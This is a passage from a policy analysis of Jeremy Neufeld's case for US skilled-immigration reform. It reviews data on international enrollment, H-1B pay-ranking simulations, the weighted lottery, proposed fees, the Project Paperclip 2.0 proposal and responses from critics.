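The sharpest recent change is in the number of students arriving. Neufeld told Congress that new international enrollment fell 17 percent in fall 2025. That figure comes from a preliminary survey by the Institute of International Education, *Fall 2025 Snapshot on International Student Enrollment* (2025). A year later, the institute's announcement of its annual *Open Doors* report (Childs 2026) gave the full count, which showed a fall of 18 percent, to 228,123 new students.

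Alonso (2026) reported in *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* that new enrollment fell a further 15 percent that fall. After the two declines, it was about 30 percent below its 2024 level. The number of people on OPT fell by 6 percent, its first decline in five years, probably in part because the government had stopped processing applications from some countries for several months.

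Most of the decline has been among master's students. Their number fell 22 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, while the number of doctoral students rose 3 percent. The doctoral increase is reassuring for AI research in the short run. But a doctorate takes years, so the doctoral total includes many students who arrived before 2025 and would be slow to show a fall in new students.

In *Brain Freeze*, first released in October 2025, Clemens and colleagues consider a lasting one-third drop in the number of foreign STEM graduates entering the American workforce. Foreign-born people with American degrees hold about 19 percent of high-skill STEM jobs and 35 percent of those held by PhDs. Losing a third of these workers would shrink the high-skill STEM workforce by 6.2 percent and its PhD workforce by 11.5 percent. After a decade, they estimate, the drop would cost $240 billion to $481 billion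 a year.

The paper assumed the one-third drop and supported that assumption with surveys. Prospective students put their chance of enrolling in the United States at 67 percent under the old rules and 48 percent if OPT ended. People often don't do what they tell a survey they will, but enrollment has since fallen by almost as much as the paper assumed. Co-author Amy Nice wrote for the Hoover Institution that visas for new students were also down by about a third.

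The long-run estimate is more doubtful because it assumes that the same share of graduates would stay. Far more people want H-1Bs than can get them, so if fewer graduates apply, a larger share of them should get one. The workforce would then lose less than a third of its foreign-trained members. This objection is weaker for PhDs, most of whom stay by other routes.

### China or an ally?

Neufeld's security argument depends partly on where the lost talent goes. Colleges in the fall 2026 survey often blamed students choosing other countries, but did not say which. Shvadron and colleagues provide better evidence for PhDs. Among PhDs who graduated between 2015 and 2019 and left within five years, about half went to Asia and a third to Europe. China received 40 percent of those who moved to East and South Asia, so at most about a fifth of all leavers went there. Only about one graduate in ten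 leaves within five years, so China gained roughly 2 percent of all the graduates.

The United States also keeps some of the benefit of these scientists' work after they leave. American patent holders account for about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to work the scientists published before leaving, and about 50 percent of citations to work they published afterward. The share from their new countries rises from 2 to 10 percent. These figures cover all the sciences, and AI companies may learn less from published research than drug or chip companies do.

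Whether graduates stay depends heavily on nationality. Of the 13 leading Chinese AI researchers who left American institutions, ten went to China. But Indian students account for most of the recent fall in enrollment. The number of Indian graduate students dropped 34 percent in 2025–26, compared with 5 percent for Chinese students. China does not gain talent when students go to an allied country instead.

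China may gain more from researchers who never leave home. Among the NeurIPS authors sampled in 2019, 56 percent of those with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. By 2022, Chinese institutions' share of all sampled authors had risen from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share had fallen from 59 to 42 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang infer that more of China's best students are staying in China, though they caution that the data are limited. American visa policy may have discouraged some from coming to the United States, but China's universities and AI companies have also given them better reasons to stay.

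## What would Neufeld change, and how has his case been received?

Neufeld wants the United States to choose skilled immigrants more carefully and to give the best of them permanent residence. Only Congress can add green cards, so his most detailed proposal keeps the number of visas the same and changes who gets them.

### Green cards

The green-card exemption that Neufeld supported in 2022 would have covered people with STEM doctorates and some master's graduates in critical industries. The House passed a bill containing the exemption by 222 to 210, and 49 former national security officials urged Congress to keep it. But negotiators left it out of the CHIPS and Science Act.

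By 2025 Neufeld was warning against green cards attached to lower degrees. *Talent Recruitment Roulette* (2025), his Institute for Progress study of the H-1B lottery, raises a similar worry about work visas. If a master's degree improves the odds of a visa, students may pay for degrees they don't need and universities can profit from selling them. Yet green cards might do the most to increase the share of graduates who stay at the master's level, since fewer than half of master's graduates stay now and most PhDs already do.

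Neufeld now favors additional green cards awarded on merit and conditional green cards for vetted nationals of allied countries. A conditional green card gives residence at once and becomes permanent if the holder meets set terms. The House's select committee on China has also backed a visa for allied nationals. Limiting the offer to allies avoids much of the espionage problem, but it would exclude Chinese researchers and, unless Congress counted India as an ally, Indian researchers, the two groups that now wait longest for green cards.

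### A new Project Paperclip

Neufeld wants the government to recruit the few people he considers most valuable. In *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*, he proposed an Office of Talent Assessment in the Defense or State Department. Government-funded research centers would look for traits that predict a scientist's future contributions, and scientists at defense laboratories would name the leading foreigners in their fields. The office would screen candidates for security risks, send recruiters to the best ones, and help recruits find jobs, housing and schools. It would have about 80 green cards a year for recruits, plus others for their families.

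The original Paperclip brought in about 1,600 German specialists, so the new office would need 20 years to match it. Some of those specialists had been Nazis whose records American officials cleaned up. Paperclip's recruits also came from a defeated and occupied country, whereas leading AI researchers today have other offers. Neufeld accepts that nobody yet knows what would persuade these researchers, and he wants the office to experiment. He notes that Paperclip went badly until the Americans copied their allies and used German recruiters to approach the Germans.

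Some of this could start without Congress. The Defense Department already has 100 H-1B visas a year for researchers on certain projects, and Neufeld reports that it uses only about 30. It could also write letters supporting O-1 visa applications. The unused visas suggest that the department's main problem is finding and attracting people. A larger quota alone would not help with that, though a permanent office might.

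### Awarding H-1Bs by pay

For the 85,000 H-1Bs under the cap, Neufeld would replace the lottery with a ranking by pay, adjusted for local living costs and for age. The age adjustment favors people with long careers ahead of them, so a 25-year-old offered $140,000 could outrank a 64-year-old offered $150,000.

His simulation uses government records of 512,951 approved petitions for the fiscal years 2018 to 2023. The records cover only lottery winners, but because the draw was random, the winners should resemble the losers. Neufeld sampled repeatedly from the records to rebuild each year's full pool of applicants, applied different selection rules to it and averaged the results of 20,000 runs. Under the lottery, new H-1B workers earned an average of $97,000. Ranking applicants by pay raised the average by 41 percent, to $137,000.

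Neufeld then converted pay into economic output. He assumed that each worker's pay grows 3 percent a year, that 10 percent of each year's entrants leave the workforce annually, and that wages make up 58 percent of output, so every dollar of pay represents about $1.72 of GDP. He also counted the earnings of workers' spouses and the money that employers waste recruiting people who then lose the lottery. On these assumptions, the current program adds $128 billion a year to GDP over a decade, and ranking by pay would add another $114 billion, which is the basis for his claim that ranking would raise the program's value by 88 percent.

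With the number of workers unchanged, the 41 percent rise in pay accounts for about $52 billion of the $114 billion (88 percent) rise in value. Lower recruitment costs account for another $2 billion. The remaining $60 billion comes from assuming that, until 2033, pay for the best-paid applicants keeps growing about three percentage points a year faster than pay for lottery winners, as it did from 2018 to 2023.

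That assumption is risky because applications were rising quickly in those years, and when more people compete for the same number of places, the top 85,000 will usually be better paid. Applications have since fallen, from about 470,000 in spring 2024 to under 360,000 a year later. A gain of roughly 40 percent is easier to defend than 88 percent. More than half of any gain would go to the immigrants themselves, because GDP includes their wages.

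### What pay misses

Neufeld concedes that a salary does not reflect everything a worker contributes. Inventors rarely collect most of the value of their inventions, and some people make their colleagues more productive without being paid for it. His security argument depends on these benefits. But he argues that salaries are still one of the strongest signals available and that a points system could add other factors.

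The national-security value of a pay ranking depends on whom it would select. *Projected Effects of the New (March 2026) H-1B Visa Lottery*, by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, tested several selection rules on applicants from 2021 to 2024.

| New H-1B workers | Random lottery | 2026 lottery, weighted by Wage Level | Ranking by pay |
|---|---|---|---|
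| Average pay | $112,309 | $121,863 | $166,778 |
| With a doctorate | About 5% | About 7% | About 11% |
| In STEM occupations | 83.6% | About 84% | 79.3% |
| In computer systems design | 49.6% | 46.4% | 25.7% |
| Former F-1 students | 47.6% | 46.1% | 48.3% |
| Indian nationals | 67.6% | 65.5% | 49.8% |
| Chinese nationals | About 13% | About 13% | About 18% |

Ranking by pay would more than double the share of people with doctorates, which fits the security case well. But the share in STEM occupations would fall, mainly because managers earn more than engineers. The Chinese share would rise by more than five percentage points. Neufeld could count that as talent denied to Beijing, but someone worried about espionage would see a larger risk.

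Startups are another difficulty because they often pay partly in shares. Neufeld would count shares as pay, but he admits that they are hard to value before investors have priced the company. The AI founders and early employees who matter most to his argument may therefore be among the hardest people to rank by pay. University researchers would be unaffected because their employers are exempt from the cap.

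### The weighted lottery

The Trump administration also tried to favor more skilled workers, but it used Wage Levels to identify them. Since March 2026, Level IV applicants have had four entries in the lottery and Level I applicants have had one. In a comment for the Institute for Progress (2025), Neufeld supported the aim but objected to the measure, because an acupuncturist earning $68,000 in Ohio can be at Level IV while a pediatric surgeon earning $260,000 in Pennsylvania is at Level I. He also warned that employers could improve a worker's odds by changing the job title. By his reckoning, a coding job in San Francisco paying $155,000 is at Level I if the title is "software developer" and at Level IV if it is "computer programmer".

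Neufeld forecast that the rule would give 10 percent more visas to large outsourcing companies, which supply IT workers to other businesses, and 7 percent fewer to former F-1 students. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) asked DHS to abandon the rule, arguing that the department had ignored the security value of keeping foreign STEM graduates. They estimated that after a decade the loss would be $72 billion to $145 billion a year.

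That estimate assumes that the rule would reduce the number of foreign STEM graduates by 10 percent, which they call conservative because many students said in a survey that they would give up on staying. They calculated a smaller direct effect, a 5.9 percent fall in the number of students moving to H-1Bs. They acknowledge that other skilled workers would get those visas, which would offset some of the loss. DHS kept Wage Levels in the final rule it issued in December 2025.

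Like Neufeld, Penn Wharton found that students would receive fewer visas, but its estimated drop is about 3 percent, less than half his figure. Its results also raise doubts about his forecast for outsourcers. The share of visas going to computer systems design, an industry that includes many outsourcing companies, fell from 49.6 to 46.4 percent. This is only indirect evidence, because outsourcers could still gain at the expense of other companies in the industry.

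In January 2025, Neufeld estimated that a strict ranking by Wage Level would give companies that rely heavily on H-1Bs 41 percent fewer visas. In October, he estimated that the weighted lottery would give them 3 percent more. Both estimates could be true because these companies file many applications at Level II, which get an extra entry in the weighted lottery but would mostly lose in a strict ranking.

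His method seems to have changed too. In January he calculated each worker's Wage Level from the salary offered, as Penn Wharton did and as the final rule does. In his October comparison of employers, he used the level certified for the job, which can be lower than the level the salary would justify. Using the certified level would make well-paid young graduates look worse off under the rule than they are.

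As a compromise, Neufeld asked DHS to keep a lottery but weight it by actual pay. Penn Wharton found that one such lottery would raise average pay by only $641 more than the Wage Level rule does. Neufeld's version gives the best-paid quarter of applicants four times as many chances as the lowest-paid quarter, which would probably have a larger effect. Most of the gain he wants still comes from ending the lottery.

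### Fees and suspensions

Neufeld also opposed the $100,000 fee. After the administration announced it, he and a colleague wrote in City Journal that the government had a rare chance to shut out outsourcing firms and raise the skills of H-1B workers. The colleague's newsletter, Statecraft, introduced the article as explaining why the changes would not fix the problems critics had identified.

The courts have so far stopped the fee. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). He found that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorized, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). A second judge has blocked the renewed version of the fee.

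The fee would have helped many of the students Neufeld wants to keep, because it applied only to workers abroad. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* estimated that employers would pay the fee for 30 to 56 percent of those workers. With fewer competitors from abroad, former F-1 students would have received 48.5 to 50.8 percent of new H-1Bs under the fee and the weighted lottery combined, up from 43.3 percent under the random lottery.

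The Department of Homeland Security's proposed $103,265 charge for every petition under the cap would remove this advantage. The department's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) presents the charge as a way to recover part of spending across the government on legal immigration, including work by the Justice, State and Labor departments. Bloomberg News' *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026) questioned whether the department's power to set fees extends that far.

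If the government adopted both this charge and the $70,000 OPT fee it proposed in October, hiring a graduate through OPT and then an H-1B would cost $173,265 in fees. The median salary of former students on new H-1Bs is about $101,000. Large AI companies might pay that much for a researcher they badly wanted, but few startups could afford to. Universities would not have to pay the H-1B charge, which would give foreign researchers another reason to stay in academia.

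On October 8, 2026, the administration also suspended Microsoft, Adobe, Cognizant, Infosys, Tata, Wipro, HCL and Capgemini from labor certification, the first step toward most employer-sponsored green cards, according to Reuters' *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026). Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling cited alleged fraud. Reuters' *US freezes green card applications from Microsoft, major IT firms* (2026) reported that the freeze covers new and pending applications and that the government opened investigations into nine universities the same day.

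Several of these companies are the outsourcers that Neufeld wants to receive fewer visas. But the suspension treats all of a company's applicants alike, so it blocks a highly paid AI researcher at Microsoft along with a junior IT contractor, whereas a ranking by pay would favor the researcher.

### Supporters and critics

The responses that name Neufeld or his institute are mostly friendly. The Glittering Eye's blog post *Reforming H-1Bs* called his advice prudent after he argued in the Wall Street Journal for reforming the H-1B visa instead of abolishing it. The Washington Examiner's *High-skilled immigrants are not, in fact, stealing our jobs* used an earlier version of his institute's forecast, in which outsourcers gained 8 percent more visas. American Compass, a conservative think tank critical of the H-1B program, co-published his Paperclip proposal and also favors awarding H-1Bs by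 pay.

Others have made parts of the same case independently. In a letter about the $100,000 fee, Representatives Liccardo, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, warned that China and Canada were opening new routes for skilled workers as America closed its own. *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests*, from the Washington foreign-policy think tank CSIS, said the fee was too expensive for many companies but the weighted lottery could work with changes. The Migration Policy Institute's *Broad and Blunt, the Trump Administration’s H-1B Changes Miss the Opportunity* accepted that the administration had identified legitimate problems but warned that its remedies could cripple the H-1B program.

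The main criticism of the program concerns its effect on American workers. American Compass cites the economist George Borjas, who estimates that H-1B workers earn 16 percent less than comparable Americans and save their employers nearly $100,000 over six years. It also reports a rival estimate of roughly 5 percent, about a third of that gap, by Adam Ozimek (Neufeld's co-author on OPT) and He. Even a 5 percent gap would give employers some reason to prefer an H-1B worker.

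The evidence on jobs is mixed, as Neufeld acknowledges. He cites a study by Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen, who compared companies that won H-1B lotteries with companies that lost and found that the new workers crowded out others. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than stories of employees training their replacements. But the study measures jobs inside the winning companies, and new ideas can create jobs elsewhere. Neufeld also cites an estimate that foreign STEM workers accounted for 30 to 50 percent of US productivity growth from 1990 to 2010.

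Changing the selection rule would do little to settle the dispute over wages. Penn Wharton estimated that each of the rules it tested would change the wages of US-born workers by less than 0.05 percentage points over five years. Those estimates compare ways of allocating the 85,000 visas, so they don't show what would happen without the program.

*The H-1B visa program is important but broken*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on low- and middle-income workers, calls for new rules and stronger labor enforcement instead of the fee. Ranking by pay would encourage employers to offer new applicants more, but it would not help current H-1B holders, who depend on their employer for permission to stay. American Compass blames that dependence for much of the underpayment. Faster green cards would address it directly, because permanent residents can leave an employer that underpays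 them.
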